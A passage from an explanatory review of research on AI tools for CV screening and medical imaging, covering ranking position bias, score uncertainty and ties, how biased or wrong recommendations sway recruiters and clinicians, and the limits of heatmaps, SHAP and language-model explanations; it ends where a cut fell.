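Even the labels on candidates can affect how a model ranks them. Du and Liu trained a model to rank batches of candidates labelled A to O, and it was most accurate when the right candidate was first in the batch. Most of this advantage disappeared when they shuffled the labels, so the model had largely been favouring the letter A. After they redesigned how the model processes CVs, the right candidate's position made almost no difference to its accuracy.

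An employer can't redesign a commercial model, but its provider can compare each pair of CVs in both orders and treat a changed result as a tie. For longer lists, the provider can shuffle the CVs several times and average the ranks. Du and Liu also tried sorting the CVs with a simpler tool first, so that likely matches came early. This improved accuracy slightly for the large commercial model and a great deal for the small one. However, it works by putting the simpler tool's top-ranked CVs in the positions the model already tends to weight more heavily, so if that tool ranks a good candidate too low, the model may too.

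Zhao and Wei also recommend testing the ranking by adding unrelated candidates to the batch. If two people swap places because a third has joined the list, the ranking is a weak basis for rejecting either.

### Do language models agree with recruiters?

Providers may cite agreement with recruiters as evidence that a ranking is sound. *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, 2025) found only a slight correlation between language models' scores and human ratings of CVs. Asking the models to reason step by step improved their ratings, but the researchers concluded that model and human ratings were not interchangeable. Recruiters also disagree among themselves, so a low correlation doesn't show which side was wrong. It does mean that a recruiter should expect to disagree with the list fairly often, and that never disagreeing would be a bad sign.

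A much higher figure comes from a working recruitment service. In *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026), recruiters' recorded judgements matched a language model's on 924 of 927 points (99.7%), such as whether a candidate's seniority suited the job. These judgements were narrower than an overall rating of a CV, so they may be easier to agree on. The recruiters had also seen the system's answer before recording their own and could simply confirm it, so the figure doesn't measure how often they would have reached the same answers alone. A buyer who hears a figure like this should ask whether the recruiters had already seen the tool's answer.

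### Showing scores and ties

The simplest way to show the gaps between candidates is to print their scores beside their names. A recruiter who sees that the fifth candidate scored 80 and the sixth scored 79 at least knows that they are close. But the scores need an explanation, because 79 could mean very different things in two tools. Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated the CVs each model would shortlist from those it would reject. It was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. If a provider switched models and kept the old cutoff, the shortlist could grow or shrink sharply even if the applicants were the same.

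The display should also show how large a gap between scores has to be to matter. With the errors in the example, the tool could mark everyone within 7 points of the fifth candidate as tied with them. Fixed bands, such as 80 to 89, work less well because they separate 80 from 79, as the original cut did.

Before purchase, a buyer can submit the same CV several times, but this reveals only part of the tool's error, because a tool that misreads a CV the same way every time will give consistent results. Submitting reworded versions of the CV reveals more of the error.

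When a list marks ties, the recruiter has to choose between the tied candidates using something other than the score. For example, ten people might fall within 7 points of fifth place when the employer has time for only five interviews. The recruiter could read the tied CVs in full, or ask each person about a requirement their CV doesn't mention. This takes longer than following the list, but the recruiter spends the extra time on the candidates the tool could not separate.

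### Expected rank and uncertain candidates

Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, built a prototype that shows recruiters how uncertain a ranking is. They worked with a widely used hiring platform and needed only its scores. The prototype repeatedly hides random parts of a candidate's profile and scores the person again, which produces a range of scores. It then repeatedly draws one score from each candidate's range and ranks everybody, to estimate how likely each candidate is to take each rank.

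A candidate's expected rank is the average of these ranks, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a third candidate with 70 points joins the two with 80 and 79 points, with the same errors as before. An ordinary list ranks them 1, 2 and 3. Their expected ranks are about 1.4, 1.6 and 3.0, so a recruiter can see that the first two are nearly level and the third is well behind.

Nair and colleagues tried this on pools of 1,000 candidates, of whom a recruiter would see 50. Most candidates were indistinguishable because their possible ranks overlapped so much. The 50 people with the best expected ranks also often differed from the original top 50. For a typical vacancy among the 16 tested, the two lists shared about 13 names. They shared 41 for a pharmaceutical warehouse job and none for a business development manager.

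This shows that the platform's scores were fragile, but not that the new lists were better. Hiding parts of a profile measures how much a score depends on particular details, and a score may rightly depend on some of them, such as a nursing licence. The researchers also ran a simulation in which they knew the true order and added noise to the scores. Ranking by expected rank recovered the true order better than ranking by single scores. However, the noisy scores were centred on the true values, so averaging them was bound to help. A real tool's scores may all be wrong in the same direction, which averaging would not correct.

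The prototype also has a second table for candidates whose rank is especially uncertain, perhaps because of an unusual career. The recruiter can choose how many of them to see. At a half-day workshop with 30 recruiters, HR specialists and policymakers, participants liked the general idea, but one pointed out that a separate table might make recruiters doubt the candidates when the uncertainty is in the tool's ranking. The researchers are considering a single list that mixes both groups. They have not yet tested whether either design helps recruiters choose better candidates.

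### Letting the tool decline to choose

A tool can also decline to rank two people when it finds no relevant difference between them. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether language models can do this. They generated pairs of CVs for 186 real job descriptions. In some pairs the candidates were equally qualified, and in others they were one to three qualifications apart. The models could pick either candidate or abstain.

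The better models did well when three qualifications separated the candidates, and less well when only one did. GPT-5 chose the stronger candidate in 98% to 99% of pairs separated by three qualifications and 83% to 90% of pairs separated by one. For most models, the great majority of errors were abstentions. An abstention takes up some of a recruiter's time, but if a model picks the weaker candidate, the stronger one could miss out on an interview. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better, but a buyer should still test for the same weaknesses.

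When comparing pairs of candidates for software engineering jobs, Gemma 3 12B, a small model, picked the stronger candidate 96% of the time on average. When the two were equally qualified, it abstained only 37% of the time and otherwise chose one. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96% of the equal pairs but picked the stronger candidate in only 72% of the unequal ones. A provider that tests only whether its tool can find the best candidate would rate Gemma highly and would not discover that it often favors one of two equally qualified candidates.

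Many hiring systems don't let the model abstain, because they have to fill a list. When the researchers forced the models to choose between equal candidates, several picked men and women, or Black and white candidates, at different rates. If the screen showed a tie, the recruiter would at least know that the CVs gave no reason for a preference.

### Looking below the cut

None of these displays helps a candidate whose CV the parser garbled. That candidate may get a low score with little apparent uncertainty, and only someone who opens the CV will notice the error. Recruiters therefore need to keep reading some CVs from below the cutoff after the employer has bought the tool.

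Reading the next few people on the list is a good way to find near-ties, but it misses candidates the tool ranked far too low. To find those, the recruiter needs a random sample of everyone the tool left out, including people it filtered out before scoring.

Finding no suitable candidates in the sample is reassuring only if the sample is fairly large. Suppose 950 of 1,000 applicants fall below the cut-off, and a recruiter reads 20 of their CVs at random and finds nobody worth interviewing. At 95% confidence, up to 14% of the 950 could still be suitable, which is about 130 people. If the recruiter reads 100 CVs and still finds nobody, the limit drops to about 3%, or fewer than 30 people. An employer that fills many similar jobs could reach 100 by reading five CVs from each of 20 vacancies. If even two or three of the 100 are from strong candidates, the recruiter can compare those CVs with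 the extracted fields and the filters to find out which step excluded them.

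## How wrong or biased recommendations change recruiters' choices

Reading CVs below the tool's cutoff only helps a good candidate if the recruiter is willing to disagree with the tool. Researchers have tested this willingness by giving people recommendations that were wrong or favoured one group, and recording whom they chose. People followed the tool almost every time in some experiments and mostly ignored it in others.

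### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to act as recruiters. The study covered 16 occupations, eight well paid, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and eight badly paid, such as housekeeper and usher. For each of four vacancies, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all about equally qualified. Their names and club memberships indicated their race. The fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable, which helped to disguise the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants.

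Participants filled the first vacancy without help. For the other three, a simulated AI tool recommended candidates. For one vacancy it was neutral, recommending one white and one non-white candidate. For another it was severely biased, recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For the third it was moderately biased, at rates the researchers had measured in three real language models, which favoured white candidates about three quarters of the time. Some participants instead saw the same bias in favour of non-white candidates.

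The table shows how often participants chose both white candidates and only one of the other two.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favouring white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favouring white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favouring non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favouring non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

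Participants showed no significant preference for either group when they had no tool or a neutral one. When the tool was moderately biased, their choices were about as biased as its recommendations. When it was severely biased, their choices matched its recommendations 85% to 91% of the time.

Participants had to choose three people, so those who agreed with the severely biased tool could still pick one candidate it had not recommended. By these figures, a white candidate's chance of an interview for a well-paid job rose from about 75% to 95% when the tool severely favoured white candidates, while a non-white candidate's fell from 75% to 55%.

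Each participant behaved fairly reasonably. Someone who has to drop one of four equally good candidates needs some way to decide, and following a recommendation is easy. The tool never recommended the unsuitable candidate, so the experiment does not show that people would choose a weaker candidate over a stronger one because of a recommendation. But if many recruiters used the same biased recommendations to break ties, they would still exclude one group.

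### Doubting the tool, and a test of unconscious bias

The tool influenced even participants who thought little of it. Among those who rated its recommendations as poor, severe bias towards non-white candidates for well-paid jobs reduced the chance of preferring white candidates by about 45 percentage points. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias moved choices by only 4 points on average when it matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted those stereotypes.

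Wilson and colleagues suggest that these participants found the stereotypical bias easier to recognise. But participants rated the tool only once, at the end, after seeing both neutral and biased recommendations, so it's hard to know which ones they had doubted. An employer who looks only at how often recruiters follow a tool might also miss this kind of uneven reliance. Zhao and Wei recommend checking whether reviewers defer to it more for some groups or types of job than for others.

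The experiment also included an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, here race and social status. Many employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Taking the test before choosing candidates, rather than afterwards, made participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job. They chose more Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs and fewer Asian candidates for low-paid jobs.

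The University of Washington, where Wilson works, describes this as a 13% drop in bias, but the evidence is mixed. The order of the tasks affected choices overall, but no comparison between particular conditions was statistically significant. The effect also did not differ detectably between vacancies with and without recommendations, so the test may have made people think about stereotypes in general without making them better at resisting a biased tool. Their scores on the test did not predict their choices.

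### Who the participants were

The participants were American adults recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work. When asked about their experience, they most often said they had done a little hiring or managing. Wilson and colleagues discarded the 15% of trials in which participants chose the unsuitable candidate.

Hiring experience made no detectable difference to the results, but this is weak evidence about professional recruiters because the question about experience also counted managing staff. Professionals have more practice, answer to an employer and may have to defend their choices. They may also have far more than five CVs to read, which could make them more inclined to rely on a recommendation. The 90% figure is good evidence that a recommendation can determine who is chosen from nearly equal candidates,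 but it is not a reliable estimate of how often recruiters follow their tools.

### Whether a better tool makes recruiters careless

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform and asked each to assess 44 applicants for a software engineering job. He paid them an average of $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's maths, so he knew which decisions were right.

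He randomly assigned the recruiters either no tool or one that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. They assessed four applicants without the tool and eight with it, learning each time whether they had been right. The results cover the remaining 32 applicants and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Tool's accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters were right | Seconds per application |
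|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% accurate tool did no better than those with the 75% accurate tool. Dell'Acqua argues that people stop making an effort when a tool is very good, so an employer may get better results from a worse one.

His mathematical model explains how this could happen. A recruiter can accept the tool's answer or spend effort to find the right one, and makes that effort only if the tool is likely enough to be wrong. Suppose the recruiter checks when the chance of a mistake is above 20%. If that chance is 25% for every application, the recruiter checks them all and, in the model, gets them all right. If it is 15%, the recruiter checks none and gets 15% of them wrong.

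Dell'Acqua kept the model's mathematics simple by assuming that checking always gives the right answer, and thinks the same tension would exist without this assumption. But the recruiters who worked alone were right only 72% of the time, less often than either imperfect tool. At that level of skill, checking helps only if recruiters notice things the tool missed and can tell when they have done so.

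The time figures also only partly support the argument. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as those with no tool, and opened about as many sections of it. Recruiters with the weaker tool spent longer, perhaps because they knew that a quarter of its recommendations were wrong.

A decision is right if the recruiter follows a correct recommendation or overrules a wrong one, so we can roughly estimate which mistakes the recruiters made. Out of 100 recommendations from the 85% tool, they followed about 7 of the 15 wrong ones and overruled about 18 of the 85 right ones. Out of 100 from the 75% tool, they followed only one or two of the 25 wrong ones but overruled about 23 of the 75 right ones. These estimates come from averages and depend on how accurate the tools were on these particular applications.

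If these figures are about right, recruiters caught far more of the weaker tool's mistakes, as Dell'Acqua's argument would lead us to expect. They may have paid more attention, or the weaker tool's mistakes may have been cruder and easier to spot. In both groups, though, most of the recruiters' errors came from overruling the tool when it was right. Those with the 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, 11 percentage points more than they managed.

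The evidence that the weaker tool led to better decisions is also weak. The difference in how often the two groups decided correctly could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The gap was clearer on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, on which the weaker tool's users scored about 7.4 and the stronger tool's users about 7.2 (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). These results do not justify buying a worse tool. The experiment is better evidence that adding a recruiter to a good tool does not automatically improve its results.

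More experienced recruiters gained slightly more from the 75% tool than from the 85% one, while less experienced recruiters did the opposite. The experienced recruiters also did worse with the nearly perfect tool: they were right about 84% of the time, compared with 87%. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that they were more likely to rely on their own judgement, which helps when a tool is often wrong but hurts when it is almost always right.

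### Overseeing a tool that discriminates

Dell'Acqua's tools were inaccurate, but he did not test whether recruiters would correct discriminatory recommendations. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half of them in HR and half in banking. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. A longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), gives separate figures for HR staff.

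The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The HR staff then chose one person to "hire" from each of 12 pairs of these people. They knew each person's gender, age, nationality, education, income and score on a short questionnaire about motivation and confidence. Their pay depended on how many sums one of the people they chose had done. The banking staff made similar choices about whom to lend money to.

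Some participants had no tool. Others had a "fair" tool, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic and for the applicant overall. The researchers told participants which kind of tool they had, and warned those with the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

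Without a tool, participants favoured women and Germans overall, although the banking staff among them favoured neither. With the fair tool, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic tool, participants discriminated against women and Italians. A warning and a human decision-maker therefore did not cancel out the tool's bias.

Participants' stated preferences about gender and nationality also affected their choices, by about the same amount whether they had a fair tool, a generic one or none. Before choosing, Germans on average said they preferred German applicants and Italians said they preferred Italian ones, although Italians who then chose without a tool favoured neither nationality. The fair tool reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because participants could still overrule it in favour of the applicants they preferred.

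The tools had these effects even though participants paid them little attention. When the tool rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) found that overseers were just as likely to follow the discriminatory tool as the fair one, though they didn't follow either very often. A small influence in the same direction, repeated over thousands of choices, was enough to change which group did better.

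Agreement was much higher in Wilson's experiment probably in large part because her candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little besides the recommendations to base their choices on. The European professionals could see differences in education, income and interview score, and many had their own ideas about which of these mattered.

Participants had a financial reason to accept the generic tool's bias. The applicants it recommended to HR staff did an average of 64.8 sums, while those the fair tool recommended did 61.2. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, professionals said they would generally put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule a recommendation. Someone whose job is to find the best performers may see no reason to correct a tool that seems to find them, even if it relies partly on gender.

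### Recruiters who distrust algorithms

Recruiters can also make worse choices by ignoring a tool. In the European experiment, HR staff with either tool chose people who did about 60 sums on average, while following the generic tool would have given them people who did about 65. Most of that gain would have disappeared without the tool's discrimination, however. The people the fair tool chose did only about as many sums as the average applicant, so HR staff lost little by ignoring it.

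Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, studied distrust among 694 professionals who screen job applications. Each read a job advertisement and assessed two invented CVs, one suitable and one not. Some received a recommendation from an algorithm, some from a human expert, and some received none. The researchers also varied whether the recommendation was consistent with the CVs.

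The professionals said they trusted the human expert more than the algorithm. The researchers had expected this, because people often think that hiring needs human judgement. But the algorithm's inconsistent recommendations still misled the professionals into favouring the unsuitable candidate over the suitable one.

It is hard to divide recruiters into those who trust tools too much and those who trust them too little. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study overruled many correct recommendations and accepted some wrong ones. A recruiter who says "I never just go with the ranking" may be right about most candidates but still follow the ranking in close calls, where it has the most influence.

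### When recruiters made a skewed list fairer

The best evidence that recruiters can improve a biased list comes from everyday work at Jobindex, the Danish job portal. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They divided the share of women in the CV database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and a lower ratio means women were less likely to be contacted.

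For vacancies where recruiters looked at the tool's list, the ratio was 0.71 among its top candidates and 0.79 among the people recruiters contacted from it. Recruiters then searched for more candidates themselves, with a ratio of 0.88, which brought the overall ratio to 0.85. When they skipped the list and only searched, the ratio was 0.81.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the tool together produced the fairest results. But recruiters chose when to use the tool's list, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the others from the start. Judging by the figures, the tool's own top candidates seem to have had a ratio of about 0.68 in the vacancies where recruiters skipped the list and 0.71 where they used it. That difference is nearly as large as the difference in the final results, so the mix of jobs could explain much of the advantage.

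The rise from 0.71 to 0.79 is more convincing because it comes from the same vacancies. Recruiters may have raised the ratio just by reading carefully. It rose at each stage, from the candidates who appeared on their screens, to those whose CVs they opened, to those they contacted. Names, photographs and gender were hidden, so recruiters also couldn't easily favour men on purpose. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the tool learned its bias from older decisions, made when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

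A ratio below 1 doesn't prove discrimination, because the database covers every occupation and some have many more men. But when Kaya and Bogers compared people within the same job category, recruiters still contacted men at a higher rate in about 85% of the 87 categories, even though their choices were fairer than the tool's list.

A shortlist with a more equal balance of men and women does not always change who gets the job. LinkedIn Recruiter adjusts its rankings to improve this balance. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) shows that a rule requiring equal numbers on the shortlist fails to increase diversity when the hiring manager's criteria closely match the tool's. Suppose a tool would shortlist seven men and three women, and the rule replaces the two lowest-ranked men with the next two women. A manager who ranks everyone as the tool does will still choose the same person at the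 top. Recruiters and managers can change the result only if they consider something about the candidates that the tool does not take into account.

### Why a biased list is hard to notice

A recruiter who follows a biased list may never make a choice that anyone can call wrong. If two candidates are equally good, inviting either is defensible, and the recruiter can truthfully give reasons for each choice, such as slightly longer experience or a clearer CV. By contrast, a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation makes a mistake about one patient, which a biopsy or a later scan may reveal.

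In the University of Washington's account of the experiment, Wilson says, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." But each participant saw only one vacancy with moderately biased recommendations, so they could not have recognised the bias, however carefully they read the CVs.

Even a recruiter who kept count would need many decisions to detect bias. A biased tool choosing between equally qualified white and Black candidates might pick the white one 75% of the time. In ten such choices, it would have only about a 53% chance of picking the white candidate eight or more times. A fair tool would also do this about once in 18 sets of ten, so eight out of ten is weak evidence of bias. In 40 choices, the biased tool would be expected to pick the white candidate 30 times. A fair tool would pick the white candidate 30 or more times in only about one in a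 thousand sets of 40, so a recruiter who saw that result would have good reason to suspect bias.

Most recruiters will not see 40 clean comparisons like these. Real candidates differ in many ways, and the recruiter would have to know which ones were equally qualified. Jobindex also hides candidates' gender, so its recruiters would have to guess it. Hiding gender helps prevent discrimination by recruiters, but it also stops them from noticing that the tool's list is mostly men. Reading a sample of CVs from below the cutoff will not reveal a small disadvantage spread over hundreds of people either.

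Data from many vacancies can reveal bias that is hard to see in one. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by algorithms from the same company. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% from Asian applicants went to positions where the algorithm's results disadvantaged their group by US discrimination standards. A recruiter working on one of these vacancies would have seen only a list of plausible candidates.

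Bommasani and colleagues also found that 4% of the people who applied for ten positions were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would produce. Each employer could consider its own rejection reasonable without knowing that the same company's algorithms had recommended rejecting the person for the other nine positions.

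## Using the tool's explanations

Many tools explain their recommendations, partly so that users can notice mistakes. A local explanation covers one output, such as a particular woman's score, while a global explanation describes how the tool works in general. Some models, such as short decision trees, need no separate explanation because a doctor can follow them from start to finish. Nobody can do this with the deep neural networks that read mammograms. Borra and colleagues explain that other methods estimate afterwards which parts of the input influenced these networks' output.

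An explanation of a tool's output can look right and still be wrong. It is faithful if it correctly describes how the tool arrived at the output, and plausible if it matches what an expert would expect. Radiologists and recruiters can usually judge only whether an explanation is plausible.

### Heatmaps

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians used or judged explanations of medical images. Twenty of the studies used heatmaps made with a method called Grad-CAM. As a neural network processes an image, it produces many coarse grids of numbers, each responding to a different visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much the cancer score would rise if the numbers in a grid rose slightly, and uses the average as that grid's weight. The heat at any position is then

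heat = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

where A₁ and A₂ are the grids' values at that position and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.6 with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 give 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28. The software stretches the result over the original image and colours it.

*An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer* rescaled its heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, so the colours show relative influence. If software rescales each image separately, even an image with a very low score has a red spot somewhere, so a red area doesn't necessarily mean that cancer is likely.

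A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the model, but not why. Red over a mass could mean that the model responded to its spiky outline, its density or a bright speck beside it. In *Grad-CAM Enabled Breast Cancer Classification with a 3D Inception-ResNet V2*, the heatmaps for benign cases often covered dense breast tissue without picking out any particular mass. A radiologist could not tell from these heatmaps which features of the tissue led the model to classify it as benign.

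Developers often test heatmaps by comparing them with areas that radiologists have outlined. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the model's attention maps scored 0.91 on a test of whether they point to the right place. That is good evidence that the heatmaps were plausible, but the model could still have relied on something else. A more direct test is to cover the area that the heatmap marks in red and have the model score the image again. If the score barely changes, that area probably didn't produce it.

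The marks that mammography tools place on suspicious regions are different, because they are part of the tools' output. In Hologic's software, for example, the highest-scoring region determines the examination's score. But the marks don't show the radiologist why a region scored so high.

### Feature contributions and similar cases

Tools that score CVs can list how much each feature added to a candidate's score. A common method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a shared payoff. Suppose a tool gives an average applicant 50 points. Knowing SQL alone would raise this to 60, management experience alone would raise it to 54, and both together would raise it to 74. SQL therefore adds 10 points if it is counted first and 20 if it is counted after management experience. SHAP averages the two and gives SQL 15 points. By the same calculation, management experience gets 9, and the two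 contributions add up to the 24 points that separate this candidate from the average applicant.

The candidate whose list shows "SQL: +15" would lose 20 points without SQL, because the tool gives extra credit for having SQL together with another attribute. A recruiter reading the list might think the loss would be only 15. The list also shows only how the tool calculated the score, so a recruiter can see that living nearby added 8 points, but not whether living nearby makes someone better at the job.

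Simple tools don't need this method. For example, the provider of the matching tool that Brännström and colleagues studied could explain any score exactly by showing its part-scores, weights and distance multiplier.

A tool can also show the user similar past cases and their outcomes. If biopsies found cancer in eight of the ten most similar mammograms, a radiologist can look at those ten and decide whether they resemble the new one. The software may have matched them only on features that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as brightness. Some models compare each image with stored examples as part of calculating the score. Other tools look up similar cases afterwards, and those cases may have had no effect on the score.

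A related method, the counterfactual explanation, describes a small difference that would have changed the result, such as "with a driving licence, this candidate would have passed". This helps to identify which rule excluded someone, but not to judge whether the rule is sensible.

### Written reasons from a language model

A language model can write reasons for its recommendations in ordinary sentences, which recruiters may find easier to read than a chart. But it writes those sentences as it writes any other text, by choosing a likely next word or part of a word, one at a time. If a tool gives a CV 82 points and then writes a paragraph of reasons, it writes text that fits that score. The reasons may match what produced the score, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it. If the model writes its reasons first, they can influence the score, though parts of the CV they don't mention may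 influence it too.

The software engineer's CV received 55 points under one surname and 78 under another. A model could truthfully cite the same programming experience to explain both scores, but neither explanation would account for the 23-point difference.

If the tool cites a fact from a CV as a reason for its score, an employer can test that reason by removing the fact and scoring the CV again several times. If the score stays the same, the fact probably mattered less than the explanation suggested. The test isn't conclusive, because the tool may have inferred the same thing from another line of the CV.

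Sánchez raises the concern that fluent, assured language may convey more confidence than an output deserves, but found no study that tested this directly. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to doing so. In the study, 22 general practitioners each diagnosed 40 lung cases with a conversational AI system, which presented its reasoning as a decision tree, flowchart, table or highlighted text. The doctors trusted the highlighted text most, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. They were right 97.5% of the time when the system was more reliable and 95.5% when it was less reliable, which left little room for any format to help. Every format included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation was better than none.

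### Conflicting results on mammograms

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence for heatmaps. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, with at least a month between readings. They read them first without AI, then with suggested grades similar to BI-RADS, and finally with suggested grades and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers changed 30% of the suggested grades by one category without telling the radiologists.

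AuntMinnieEurope gives the number of times that radiologists followed the altered grades:

| When the wrong grade appeared | Followed it without a heatmap | Followed it with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's own decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After the radiologist's first decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The researchers call the errors in the top row automation bias and those in the bottom row anchoring, although in the bottom row the radiologists gave up a correct first answer after seeing the AI's.

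The heatmaps appear to have halved both kinds of error, but the radiologists always used them last, after reading the same mammograms twice. They probably remembered few individual images after a month, but they may have become better at this set of cases or learned that the suggested grades were often wrong. The researchers could have checked this by having half of the radiologists use the heatmaps before the plain suggestions. The lung cancer study mentioned above has the same weakness. Its three radiologists first read every scan without heatmaps, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they reread the scans with them.

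The benefit also appears smaller after statistical adjustment. In the top row, the odds of following a wrong grade fell by about 62% in the raw counts, but by 44% after adjustment. From the original rate of 36%, a 44% fall in the odds would leave about 24% of wrong grades followed, rather than 18%.

The way the researchers created the errors may also have made them easier to catch. They altered the grades, but the heatmaps came from a real model. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, radiologists might have noticed when one did not fit the grade beside it. When a real tool makes a mistake, its heatmap and grade come from the same faulty calculation and are more likely to agree.

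The two least experienced radiologists improved most, from following 41.7% of wrong grades (25 cases) to 20.0% (12 cases). This is weak evidence about junior radiologists in general because it comes from only two people and few cases.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found no such benefit. They randomly assigned 92 radiologists to groups with different information, so no one read the same images first without heatmaps and then with them. Each radiologist graded both breasts in 15 mammograms, and 8 of the 30 suggested grades were wrong. One group saw only the suggestions. Another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both a heatmap and a chart showing how features such as a mass's shape and the patient's age had supposedly affected the suggestion.

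Across the whole experiment, radiologists gave the correct grade 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Their errors did not differ significantly between the three groups. The researchers tested videos about the strengths of AI, its weaknesses or both in four further groups, which had all the explanations. The videos made no significant difference either.

This experiment also has limits. It split 92 radiologists into seven groups of about 13, so it could have missed a modest benefit. More than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and a senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand. But random assignment makes it a fairer test of explanations than a comparison in which the heatmaps always came last. Heatmaps may help, but a hospital should not count on them to halve its radiologists' automation bias.

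### Faster agreement and biased models

An American experiment in 2022 compared two ways of explaining an AI tool's advice on chest X-rays. It involved 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest from internal or emergency medicine. Each looked at eight X-rays and then saw advice from a simulated tool, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians received a local explanation, with boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw the X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. The researchers treated this as a global explanation because it illustrated how the tool makes comparisons.

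| Advice | Physicians' accuracy with boxes | Physicians' accuracy with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, physicians with either kind of explanation gave the correct diagnosis only about a quarter of the time, and the small difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Physicians with boxes spent less time considering the advice and accepted it faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers describe this as reliance without verification. The physicians were apparently unaware of it, since the kind of explanation had no detectable effect on how useful they found the advice.

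The boxes were still better overall. They raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong. By these figures, they would do more good than harm unless the tool was wrong more than 75% of the time. But because every physician received some kind of explanation, the experiment can't show whether boxes are better than plain advice. It also gives no sign that boxes help doctors catch errors.

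Another danger is a model that repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023) gave AI predictions to clinicians in 13 US states and randomly assigned them to see explanations or not. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, they were right 73% of the time before seeing any AI predictions.

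Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with predictions and explanations from a standard model. It fell by 11.3 points with predictions from a deliberately biased model, and explanations did not prevent the harm. Different clinicians saw the two versions, so the comparison avoids the problem in the study with six radiologists. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that more than 450 clinicians took part, so the result is also less likely to depend on a few unusual people.

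An image-based explanation may be a poor way to reveal bias. If a model overestimates the risk of pneumonia in older patients, colouring part of an X-ray doesn't show that age affected the result. A doctor would have to notice a pattern across many patients, but each explanation covers only one.

### What 51 studies add

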